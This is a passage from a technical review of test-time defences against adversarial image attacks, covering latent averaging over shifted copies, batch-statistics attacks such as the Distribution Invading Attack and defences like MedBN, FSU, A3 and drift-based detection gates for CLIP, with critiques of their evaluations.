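*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to correct activations without fitting or optimising anything. It uses stochastic resonance, a signal-processing technique that recovers detail lost to coarse measurement by adding small disturbances, measuring repeatedly and averaging the results. The defence disturbs the image by shifting it a few pixels.

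The method makes a copy of the image for every whole-pixel shift of up to d pixels horizontally and vertically. That gives (2d + 1)² copies including the original, or 9 for d = 1 and 49 for d = 3. Each copy passes through the first part of the network. The method then shifts the resulting feature maps back into line with the original image, averages them, and passes the average to the remaining layers:

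average features = (1/N) · Σ (features of shifted copy i, shifted back).

Feature maps are usually coarser than the image, so a one-pixel shift in the image may correspond to only a fraction of a position in the map. For vision transformers, which process an image in square patches, the method enlarges the map to the size of the image, shifts it back, averages, and then shrinks the result.

The method uses every shift up to the limit, so despite its name it doesn't have to be random. A tester can therefore differentiate through it without averaging over random draws.

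The object's features should line up across copies after the shift back, while the effects of an adversarial perturbation should differ between copies and partly cancel when averaged. If these effects were equally large and uncorrelated, averaging N copies would divide their typical size by √N, or by 7 for 49 copies.

Lao and colleagues measured how far this holds in a small vision transformer, using an attack that took all the shifts into account. The average correlation between copies was 0.09 in the first layer and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the later ones. If ρ is the average correlation and the effects are equally large, the typical size after averaging is about

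√(1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ)

times the original. With ρ = 0.35 and 49 copies, this is 0.60, so averaging removes about 40% of the perturbation's effect instead of 86%. With unlimited copies it would still be 0.59. Much of the perturbation therefore survives, and adding more copies soon stops helping.

Accuracy also depends on where the network averages the copies. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet under PGD at 8/255, averaging after the second of four main blocks raised accuracy from 8.5% to 24.9%, while averaging after the third raised it to 21.8%. The suggested explanation is that features in deeper layers line up less well after a shift.

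### Six tasks and one adaptive test

The paper covers a much wider range of tasks than most in this literature. Besides classification, it tests averaging on stereo matching (estimating depth from two cameras), optical flow (tracking motion between video frames), estimating depth from a single image, labelling every pixel in street scenes, and matching images with captions. Averaging improved results on all six tasks, and classification accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

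Some of the headline figures need qualification. In stereo matching, averaging cut the mean error under PGD from 64.0 to 18.0, a reduction of 72%. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, cut the error to 11.1 in the same test, although averaging did better against larger perturbations. For image captions, the paper reports recovering 83.8% of the performance lost to the attack, but its table shows that this figure comes from combining averaging with adversarial training. Averaging alone recovered about 62%. In the street scenes, averaging raised the score under one attack at 4/255 from 0.5% to 9.1%, which is a large relative gain but still too low to be useful.

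Only one row of results comes from an attack designed for the defence. It uses an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Defence and attacker | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Worst of four attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 85.0% | 46.4% | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| Averaging, attack not adapted to it | 84.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.8% |
| Averaging, attacker uses every shifted copy | 84.9% | 52.4% | 51.0% | Not reported |

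Averaging still added 6 points under PGD when the adaptive attacker knew every shift and used the gradient from every copy. This is better evidence than the original papers gave for closed-loop control or Dent.

The missing AutoAttack result matters because the 49.8% accuracy is weak evidence that averaging helps. If Lao and colleagues generated the adversarial images by attacking the network without averaging, AutoAttack by default left unchanged the 44.1% of images it could not break. The defended network would classify nearly all of these correctly, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen below 44%. Running AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks through all the copies, with several restarts, would show whether averaging really adds 6 points of robustness.

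The results on networks trained without adversarial examples deserve more suspicion. Averaging raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without convolutions, from 0.03% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, but the paper doesn't describe this attack as adaptive. If averaging removes only about 40% of the perturbation's effect, an attacker who accounts for the averaging should be able to reduce such a network's accuracy much further.

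Lao and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because memory use rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for a single ImageNet-sized image. Many ordinary graphics cards have that much memory. An attacker can also avoid the increase by computing the average features first, finding the gradient with respect to that average, and then sending it back through one copy at a time. This gives exactly the same gradient with roughly the memory needed for one copy. The extra time is no great obstacle either, since the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 took about eight times as long as the ordinary one.

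### What the corrections cost

FSU adds almost nothing to the time a network needs to classify an image. The other methods run all or part of the network repeatedly:

| Method | Extra work for each prediction | Measured cost, relative to the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control, 5 iterations | 5 forward and 4 backward passes | 59 times the running time |
| Dent, 1 step | 1 update of the normalisation layers | 3.6 times the operations |
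| Dent, 10 steps | 10 updates | 25.9 times the operations |
| Shifted copies, d = 1 | 9 forward passes up to the averaging layer | 1.2 times the running time |
| Shifted copies, d = 3 | 49 forward passes up to the averaging layer | 1.7 times the running time |

Dent's best results needed more computation than the table shows. If computation keeps rising at the same rate with each step, 30 steps would take about 75 times as many operations as the plain network, and the six steps of Dent+ would take about 16 times as many.

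The low figures for shifted copies are somewhat misleading, because a graphics processor that handles one image at a time has spare capacity and can process the copies in parallel. A busy server has no spare capacity, so the layers before the average could need up to 49 times as much computation. Averaging early in the network limits the extra computation, because the later layers run only once.

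Chen and colleagues admit that closed-loop control requires too much extra computation for real applications. Their faster solver starts from the nearest points on the fitted surfaces instead of from zero, and updates each layer's offsets several times during every pass through the network. It needs fewer full passes, but does not address the adaptive attack.

Using far more computation may provide some robustness. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a new network each time a set of test images arrived, using random numbers that the attacker could not know. Each set required 110 passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, this method was 54.1% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 45.3% for an ordinary adversarially trained network under AutoAttack.

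## What if the attacker controls other inputs in the batch?

Closed-loop control and averaging over shifted copies correct each image separately. Test-batch normalisation, Dent and FSU also use the other images in the batch, so an attacker who can add images to it can influence how the network classifies someone else's image without altering that image. Normalising with stored statistics prevents this, because each output then depends on one image alone.

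### How one image changes another's output

Suppose, for simplicity, that each image's feature map in some channel is constant, and that four ordinary images have values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The batch mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07. If an attacker adds a fifth image with a value of 6.0, the mean and standard deviation both rise to 2.0.

Before the attack, batch statistics turned the second image's 1.1 into (1.1 − 1.0)/0.07, or about 1.4. Now they turn it into (1.1 − 2.0)/2.0, or −0.45. If the next operation sets negative values to zero, the network loses this channel's response to an unaltered image. The outputs for the four ordinary images lie between −0.55 and −0.45, so the layer has removed most of the differences between them. The median of the five values before normalisation is still 1.0.

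### The Distribution Invading Attack

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Tong Wu and colleagues turned this dependence into an attack. They assume a service that adapts its network to each batch before classifying it. The attacker can add a few images to the batch, and in most of the experiments these must be valid images but don't have to look normal. The attacker knows the network's weights and can see everyone else's images but not change them, as a malicious employee might.

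The aim is to make the network give an untouched image x* a wrong label y* of the attacker's choice. The attacker looks for added images M that

minimise L(x*, y*), with the statistics computed from M and the other images together.

The attack repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Run the whole batch through the network, recomputing the means and variances at every layer.
2. Compute the loss of the target image for the wrong label.
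3. Follow the gradient back through the statistics to the pixels of the added images.
4. Move each of those pixels by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.

Some adaptation methods also update weights on each batch. The attacker can ignore this update when computing the attack, and so doesn't need to know which method the service uses. Including the update made the attack about ten times slower and usually changed the success rate by less than a percentage point.

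The tests used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, versions of the familiar datasets with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Each batch held 200 images, with one randomly chosen target and a random wrong label. Against test-batch normalisation, the attack succeeded this often:

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
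| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 100% | – |

Small batches gave little protection when 10% of the images were malicious. Attacks with one malicious image in a batch of ten succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and every time on ImageNet-C.

The attack can also be hard to notice. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, 32 malicious images were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, adding a loss term to keep the other images' labels stable limited their drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. To cause general disruption, an attacker can instead raise the loss on all the ordinary images. Twenty malicious images raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 47.8% to 79.0%.

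The least realistic part of the threat model is that the attacker can see other people's images, so Wu and colleagues also tested the attack using training images in their place during the optimisation. With five malicious images, the success rate fell from 92% to 64%, and to 60% when the attacker did not know which batch would contain the target. With ten, it was 100% in all three cases. These figures are imprecise because they come from one kind of corruption, which fills only 25 batches, but they suggest that an attacker can make up for missing information by adding a few more malicious images.

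Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80% when the batch contained eight malicious images, but with 32 the rate was still above 70%.

### Mixing in stored statistics

The attacker cannot change the stored statistics, so blending them with the batch statistics limits the damage. Let ρ again be the weight on the batch. With ρ = 0.4 and a stored mean of 1.0, the malicious image in the example moves the layer's mean to 1.4 instead of 2.0. To reach 2.0 again, the attacker would have to raise that image's value from 6.0 to 13.5, or add more malicious images.

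Wu and colleagues tested blending on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images per batch. At ρ = 0.4, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against adversarially trained networks. Accuracy on the corrupted images suffered only when ρ was below 0.4. Setting ρ to zero would stop the attack completely but lose the benefit of batch statistics.

The researchers found that the attack shifts the statistics of later layers most, so their second mitigation used only stored statistics in the last few normalisation layers and kept the blend elsewhere. Doing this in eight layers reduced the attack's success rate against the ordinary network by about a further 40%. Extending it to 16 layers reduced accuracy by about 2%. At best, the two mitigations together reduced the success rate by about 50% for the ordinary network and 40% for an adversarially trained one, and the researchers warn that more malicious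 images may still get through.

The weight is hard to choose. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) uses statistical theory to set it, balancing the bias of the stored statistics against the sampling error of the new ones. This suits a natural change such as fog, but malicious images are not a random sample. The safest weight against them therefore depends on how many the attacker can add, which the defender does not know.

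### The median instead of the mean

In 2024, Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *MedBN*, proposed replacing the batch mean with the median. For each channel, their layer pools the values at all positions in all the images and computes

centre = median of the values,

spread² = average of (value − centre)².

The layer then subtracts the centre and divides by the spread as usual, and the network needs no retraining. Park and colleagues prove that one malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. The median stays within the range of the ordinary values if fewer than half of the values are malicious.

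The proof does not cover the spread, which is still an average. In the example, the centre stays at 1.0, but the malicious image raises the spread from 0.07 to about 2.2. The second image's output therefore falls from 1.4 to about 0.04. Using a median for the spread as well would prevent this. Park and colleagues tried it and found that it defended well but reduced accuracy too much. On ImageNet-C, the error rate without an attack rose to 85.1%, from 69.6% with MedBN.

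The median can also move a fair distance within the range of ordinary values. If 20% of the values in a batch are malicious and all of them are very high, the batch median is the 62.5th percentile of the ordinary values, which is 0.32 standard deviations too high for a bell-shaped distribution. With 40% malicious values, the error grows to 0.97 standard deviations.

MedBN nevertheless did well in its authors' tests, which used the Distribution Invading Attack with 100 steps on more heavily corrupted images:

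| | CIFAR-10-C, 20% malicious | CIFAR-100-C, 20% malicious | ImageNet-C, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, batch mean | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| Attack success, both of Wu and colleagues' mitigations | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| Attack success, MedBN | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Error without attack, batch mean | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% |
| Error without attack, MedBN | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |

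Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by less than a point on the CIFAR datasets and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. It protected less well as the share of malicious images grew. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with 10 malicious images in 200, and 38% with 80. A simpler defence, which takes 80% of its statistics from a running average of earlier batches, limited the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 18.2% on its own and 8.7% when combined with the median.

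Obfuscated gradients may explain part of this result for MedBN. A small change to any value other than the median doesn't move the median, so the gradient through the median is zero for almost every value, even though moving many values together would shift it. Park and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that pulled the malicious images' median towards that of the ordinary ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time, against 18.4% for the standard attack, so its results are little evidence of what a well-designed adaptive attack could do.

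### Attackers who know less

An attacker can get around the median's missing gradient by computing the malicious images on a network with ordinary batch normalisation and then submitting them to MedBN. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* reports about 80% success with this method. The images shift the ordinary batch statistics, and enough of that shift carries over to the median for the attack to work.

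This attack has a different goal from Wu and colleagues'. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch or a wave pattern, and wants the network to give every image containing it a chosen label. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that somebody else photographs. The 80% is not directly comparable with the 19.2% in the table, because the target images here contain a trigger instead of being untouched, but it is still good evidence that gradient-based tests overstated MedBN's protection.

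The attacker in this study knows the network's original weights, but not the adaptation method, the updated weights or any other user's images. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly divides a private set of images into three groups that stand in for triggered, ordinary and malicious images. The malicious perturbations, of up to 16/255, have to work across many such divisions. Against five adaptation methods, the attack succeeded 79–96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C, while the overall mix of predicted labels hardly changed. Averaging the weights over time cut success to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images raised it to 41%.

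Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work overstated the danger by giving attackers too much access. They adapted the Distribution Invading Attack for an attacker who cannot see other users' images or the current weights. Against Tent, which lowers the entropy of predictions much as Dent does, the adapted attack raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 26.0%. The error rates of six other methods rose by less than 1.5 points.

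Their own attack did far more damage to Tent, whose error rate reached 73.9%, but two methods that average their weights over time stayed below 20%. Much of this damage builds up through weight updates from batch to batch. Test-batch normalisation and FSU don't update weights, and Dent resets after every batch, so their main danger comes from the current batch.

Su and colleagues added a penalty that kept each malicious image's feature statistics close to those of its clean version. For one form of the attack, this raised Tent's error rate from 20.2% to 54.1%. Malicious images can therefore do more harm when their feature statistics look normal, which matters for any defence that looks for unusual ones.

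An attacker may also lack labels. Wu and colleagues' general-disruption attack uses the correct labels of the other images, which even an insider would not have, and it loses most of its effect without them, according to Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*. Their Feature Collapse Attack replaces the labels with a measure of how far each image's features lie from the centre of its predicted class. It roughly matched the attack with labels, and in some cases raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C by over 4 points more than that attack did. Rifat and colleagues describe existing defences, including MedBN, as almost ineffective against it. The targeted attack does not have this problem with labels, because it needs only the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

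Attackers may not control where their images land in the stream either. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) scattered malicious inputs through it at random and found that a small share could significantly degrade a model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where separate clients personalise a model at test time.

### What carries over to FSU

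Nobody appears to have tried these attacks on FSU, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from its formulas. FSU keeps each image's own mean and standard deviation and uses the batch only to set the size of the noise. A malicious image therefore cannot push another image's feature map in a chosen direction, but it can make the map much noisier.

In the example, the spread of the channel means, u, rises from 0.07 to 2.0 when the malicious image joins the batch. With α = 1, the noise on every ordinary image becomes 28 times as large. More generally, if a share q of the images have means at a distance d from the average of the others, then

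new u² = (1 − q) · u² + q(1 − q) · d².

If 5% of the images lie ten times the usual spread from the centre, u grows by a factor of 2.4. Under test-batch normalisation, the same images would move the centre by half the usual spread.

An attacker could most obviously use the other inputs to disrupt predictions in general, but a targeted attack may also be possible. In the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the noise reaches the class scores almost directly. An attacker could inflate u in channels that matter mainly to one class, so that its score swings widely while the others stay fairly stable. If the swings were large enough, that class would have the highest score in about half of all single passes. It is unknown whether valid images can produce such a pattern.

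An attacker who controls the whole batch can also remove the noise by filling the batch with copies of one adversarial image. Controlling only part of the batch helps too. If 90% of the images have channel means equal to the average for the other 10%, u falls to 32% of its usual value.

Storing typical values of u and v in advance would block both tricks, although FSU presents using only the current batch as an advantage. Replacing u with a median-based spread would limit the inflation, but not if the attacker supplies most of the batch.

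### Batches of one and mixed batches

If each image is classified alone, an attacker cannot affect how other people's images are classified. Wu and colleagues note that adaptation methods designed for single images avoid their attack, but usually perform worse because one image carries less information about the test conditions. Test-batch normalisation and FSU are not suited to single images, because test-batch normalisation removes a lone image's channel means and FSU leaves the image unchanged.

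Batches that mix clean and attacked images cause trouble even if the attacker has no interest in the clean ones. Suppose that an attack raises a channel's mean by d in a share q of the images. The batch mean rises by q·d, and the layer subtracts this from every image:

| Share of images attacked | Shift left in attacked images | Shift added to clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 | 0.99d | −0.01d |
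| 25% | 0.75d | −0.25d |
| 50% | 0.5d | −0.5d |
| 100% | 0 | No clean images |

The layer corrects the attacked images only by moving the clean ones the wrong way. Awais and colleagues' gains came from the last row. Using the median instead of the mean does not avoid this problem. When the shifts are small compared with the ordinary spread, the median moves about as far as the mean. When a minority of images have large shifts, the median hardly moves, which protects the clean images but leaves the attacked ones uncorrected.

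*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) presents a defence for such mixed streams. It makes several blurred or otherwise altered copies of each image, measures how well the network's features agree across the copies, discards the copy that agrees least and takes a weighted average of the predictions for the rest. The existing adaptation method then learns from this average. The defence made several adaptation methods more robust on PACS and two similar datasets, with varying proportions of attacked images.

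The attacks in these tests came from a separate model and did not take the defence into account. Koziak and Guo also compute the agreement scores over the whole batch. If the unaltered originals score lowest, the method discards every original in the batch. An attacker with enough images in the batch might be able to force this, and the network would then classify everyone else's images from altered copies alone.

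## What must the defender know about the attack?

If a defender could pick out the attacked images in a mixed batch, the correction could leave the clean ones alone. Most of the methods described so far do not attempt this and treat every image in the same way. They still differ in how much information about attacks goes into building them. A defender may use:

- attack examples, meaning adversarial images on which the network trains;
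- tuning information, meaning the expected type or strength of attack, which helps in choosing settings such as a layer or a noise level;
- detection, meaning a judgement about whether a particular input or batch is adversarial;
- no information about attacks at all.

A defence that needs no attack examples can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Closed-loop control fits its surfaces to clean images only, and an adaptive attack with a budget of just 2/255 cut its accuracy to 5.6%. Adversarial training does need attack examples, but the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Defenders can generate such examples without observing a real attack, by running PGD on their own network. They only have to assume a type of perturbation and a budget.

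### What each method uses

| Method | Attack examples in training | Attack results in choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Test-batch normalisation | Optional | None needed |
| RobustNorm | No | No, training speed determined the power of 0.2 |
| ABNN | No | None reported |
| FSU with natural training | No | FGSM results determined the layer |
| FSU added to an adversarially trained network | Yes, in the network's original training | None reported |
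| FSU fine-tuning | Yes | PGD and AutoAttack results for 15 pairs of noise levels |
| Closed-loop control | No | Unclear, as some settings are unpublished |
| Dent | Optional | AutoAttack comparison of which parts to update |
| Averaging over shifted copies | Optional | PGD comparison of where to average |

"Optional" means that the method runs on both naturally and adversarially trained networks. The type of training affects how the results can be interpreted. For example, the only adaptive test of shifted copies used an adversarially trained network, so most of the robustness already came from training on attack examples.

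None of the nine detects attacks, but how well test-batch normalisation works depends on the share of adversarial images in the batch. It barely corrects a single attacked image among 127 clean ones. The defender doesn't have to enter the share as a setting, but needs to know it to predict whether the method will help.

### How much attack information does FSU use?

According to *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, the FSU module "does not rely on adversarial information". This is true of its formula, which uses only random numbers and the statistics of the current batch. Not needing adversarial information also keeps training fast. On CIFAR-10, natural training took 6,826 seconds without FSU and 7,152 seconds with it, while every adversarially trained network timed in the paper took more than 100,000 seconds.

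The choice of layer did use attack information. For the naturally trained networks, positions for the module were compared by two-fold cross-validation, with training on one half of the training images and accuracy under FGSM measured on the other. The best position during training was after the first convolution block for CIFAR-10, the third for SVHN and the fourth for CIFAR-100. During attacks and predictions, it was after the fourth block for all three.

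Cross-validation kept the test images out of the choice of layer, but the layer was still chosen using the same type of attack as in the test. FGSM follows the sign of the gradient, and so do PGD and the other iterative attacks in the same table of results. A layer could also score well against a single-step attack whether the noise repairs the feature maps or merely makes the gradient less useful. The procedure could therefore have picked a layer where the noise doesn't repair the feature maps.

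Cross-validation was too slow for the stronger attacks, so the module was placed near the end of every network without tuning the layer. But these networks had already been adversarially trained, so the defender still has to generate all the attack examples which that training requires, even though the module itself never uses them.

### Fine-tuning FSU with attack examples

Fine-tuning uses attack information directly. For each batch of training images, the algorithm goes through these steps:

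1. Attack every clean image, using any chosen attack method.
2. Pass the clean and attacked versions through the network, and measure each channel's mean and standard deviation for both at the chosen layer.
3. Compare the two versions of each image. If the attack raised a channel's mean, draw only a positive random number for the noise on that mean. If the attack lowered it, draw only a negative one. Do the same for the standard deviation.
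4. Rebuild the attacked feature maps with this one-sided noise, scaled as usual by the variation within the attacked batch.
5. Update the weights using the clean, attacked and rebuilt versions together.

The noise pushes each statistic further in the direction in which the attack had already moved it. Suppose that a channel's mean is 3.0 for the clean image and 3.4 for the attacked one, that the means vary across the attacked batch with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that α is 0.3. One-sided Gaussian noise has an average size of 0.80, so the new mean is on average

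3.4 + 0.3 · 0.80 · 0.5 = 3.52.

The shift has grown from 0.4 to 0.52. With α = 0.9 it would grow to 0.76.

This adds to the attack's distortion instead of correcting it. In the earlier example, where an attack squeezed three means together, one-sided noise would on average push the outer two still closer. The authors compare the effect to that of a stronger attack during fine-tuning, so the procedure is a form of adversarial training with an extra perturbation inside the network.

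The third step also cannot run at test time, because the defender would need the clean original of every attacked image. The paper presents fine-tuning as an alternative to running FSU during attacks and predictions, but does not specify whether the fine-tuned networks also ran FSU in the tests. If they did not, their results reflect only a change in training, with no test-time correction.

The best noise level depended on the attack. Fine-tuning one adversarially trained network for 20 passes through the data, with 15 different pairs of α and β, produced 15 versions. All 15 were more accurate than the original under PGD with 20, 40 and 100 steps, but only eight were more accurate under AutoAttack, including all seven with α at 0.3 or below. The largest gains under PGD-100 came at α = 0.5, where accuracy rose from 50.4% to as much as 51.7%, but five of the six versions at that value did worse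 than the original under AutoAttack. A defender who tuned α with PGD would probably have picked a value that reduced robustness to AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

### Separate branches for clean and attacked images

Fine-tuning passes clean and adversarial images through the same normalisation layers. Other methods give each kind its own normalisation branch, as in Xie and Yuille's network. The defender can easily choose the right branch in training, having generated the adversarial images, but isn't told at test time which images are adversarial.

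AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids choosing a branch for each image by discarding the adversarial branch after training and always using the clean one. This works because AdvProp has a different aim, which *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* describes as improving image recognition. A defender who wanted robustness could use the adversarial branch for every image instead, but would lose some clean accuracy.

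A network can also choose for itself. MultiBN, a 2021 defence for video classifiers by Lo and Patel, has a branch for each type of attack in its training and a small trained network that picks the branch for each video. Gated batch normalisation does something similar for images with different types of perturbation, such as L2 and L∞. Its small network estimates how likely each type is, and the layer blends the branches in those proportions. If the clean branch gives 0.4 for some value, the L∞ branch gives −0.2, and their estimated probabilities are 75% and 25%, the output is

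0.75 · 0.4 + 0.25 · (−0.2) = 0.25.

These designs need both attack examples and detection. The examples take a long time to generate because the defender has to attack the training images in several ways, and the ABNN paper notes that training for several attack types often takes much longer than ordinary adversarial training. The network has no branch for a new type of attack, so it has to handle it with branches made for other inputs.

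If a defence relies on detecting adversarial images, the attacker can also try to fool the detector. In Zhang and colleagues' two-branch network, robust accuracy was 46.2% with the γ and β learned from adversarial images and almost zero with those learned from clean ones. If a selector sent each image to one branch, and an attacker could make it mistake half of the adversarial images for clean ones, robust accuracy would fall to about 23%. The attacker can search for a perturbation that both raises the loss and makes the selector classify the image as clean.

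### Amplifying and attenuating channels

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, avoid detection by applying the same kind of correction to every input. Their module, A3, rescales whole channels near the end of the network. It averages each feature map and uses a learned matrix to turn these averages into a mask, which marks some of the channels. Let s₁ be the sum of the absolute activations in all channels and s₂ the sum in the marked ones. The module computes

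f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

In attenuation mode, the defence multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is 0.67, so the marked channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two-thirds. Amplification mode enlarges the channels instead. With the same f, the marked channels grow by 67% and the others by 33%.

The network uses attenuation for every prediction at test time. It uses amplification only in training, as an example of what to avoid. One term in the training loss penalises the network when an attacked image has a higher classification loss with attenuation than with amplification. Another term rewards scores that are closer to those of the clean image with attenuation than to those of the amplified version.

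Both parts of A3 need adversarial images, so the method depends on attack examples even though it uses no information about the attack at test time. Gonçalves and colleagues generated these images with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and used A3 together with three standard kinds of adversarial training.

Their tests also make it possible to separate the effect of training from that of the correction, because they switched the module off in a finished network. These are the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

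| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Trained and tested with A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test time | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained and tested with A3, simple on/off mask | 83.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% |

A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.0 points, but 2.4 of those points remained when the module was turned off. Rescaling at test time therefore added only about 0.6 points, and the rest came from training.

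Under PGD-20, by contrast, switching the module on added 7.1 points. Most of this extra gain disappeared under AutoAttack or when a simple on/off mask replaced the usual one. The usual mask adds random numbers to a smooth approximation of an on/off choice, which lets gradients pass through it. The authors argue that this makes training more effective, but the large gap between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that the mask also makes PGD's gradients less useful.

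Gonçalves and colleagues looked for signs of obfuscated gradients and found none. Accuracy fell when attacks used more steps or larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. They do not report an attack that averages gradients over the mask's random draws. The 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack is the better estimate of what A3 adds, and a larger network showed a similar gain, from 48.2% to 51.6%.

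### Deciding whether to intervene

Two defences from 2026 try to detect attacks before correcting anything. Both protect CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that labels an image by comparing its features with those of written class names.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, add strong random noise to an image and measure how far CLIP's features move:

drift = ‖features of the image − features of the noisy image‖.

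Adversarial images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. The researchers suggest that an attack moves the features into a small region that resists weak noise but not strong noise. Their gate applies a correction only if the drift exceeds 0.85. Otherwise CLIP classifies the image as usual.

One correction the gate can trigger is a counterattack, an existing defence that perturbs the image to move its features as far as possible from where they started. The original counterattack had its own gate, based on weak noise. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight datasets, under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how common attacks must be before the defence raises overall accuracy.

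| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Share of attacked inputs needed to beat no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% | 44% |
| Counterattack with the weak-noise gate | 61.7% | 69.7% | 17% |
| Counterattack with the strong-noise gate | 73.2% | 69.6% | 4% |

If a share q of the inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · accuracy under attack.

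The paper's headline figure is the plain average of the two accuracies, which rose from 65.7% to 71.4% with the new gate. This average equals overall accuracy when half of all inputs are attacks (q = 50%), a far larger share than most services would ever receive. At q = 1%, the best version in the table is slightly less accurate overall than no defence, although a defender may still want it if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

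The gate had its largest effect on clean images, about 90% of which skipped an unnecessary correction. It also helped clean images under a second defence, which averages the features of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the image's own features to and then past that average. In one setting, gating raised this defence's clean accuracy from 55.2% to 72.9% and lowered its accuracy under attack by only 1.3 points.

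Malik and colleagues chose the gate's threshold and the strength of the test noise by comparing accuracy on clean and attacked images from the same eight datasets they used for the main results. But the method also worked on ImageNet and four variants of it.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, estimate how strong a correction each image needs as well as whether it needs one. They measure the drift with two levels of noise and compute

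r = (drift with more noise − drift with less noise) / drift with less noise.

The defence then averages the features of ten noisy copies, as before, but sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0.03 + 0.042 · r. If the drift is 0.2 with less noise and 0.3 with more, r is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.051. If the second drift is 0.6 instead, r is 2 and the standard deviation rises to 0.114. The defence also adds r to a measure of how much CLIP's prediction changes when the image is altered slightly, and corrects the image only if the sum is at least 0.7.

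On 12 datasets, clean accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP. The results under ten-step PGD were:

| | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ReACT-CLIP | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy with the best other defence | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial images detected | 93.2% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 100% |

The defence wrongly intervened on 4.6% of the clean images that CLIP had classified correctly. Even at this low rate, false alarms would outnumber real detections in most uses. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the defence would flag about 46 clean images for each adversarial one. These false alarms do limited harm, because a mild correction often leaves the label unchanged.

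Malik and colleagues call ReACT-CLIP training-free, and they don't give it the budget of each attack. But they set its noise formula using PGD images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, at all four budgets in the table. The formula carried over to larger budgets and to ImageNet, where accuracy stayed between 41% and 43% at all four budgets. Attack examples from one dataset may therefore be enough to calibrate the formula, at least for similar attacks.

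### Can an attacker get past the detector?

The steady accuracy in the table suggests that the attacks were not the strongest possible. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can use any perturbation that fits within 1/255, so a larger budget can never weaken the best possible attack. Yet ReACT-CLIP was more accurate at 16/255 than at 1/255. The attacks did not account for the defence, so the larger budget mainly made them easier to detect.

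Both papers computed their attacks on undefended CLIP and assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. This setup may describe an attacker who downloads the public model and tries the resulting adversarial inputs on someone else's service. Their results do not show how well detection works once the attacker knows about the gate.

For the gate with strong noise, an adaptive attacker could look for a perturbation δ that maximises

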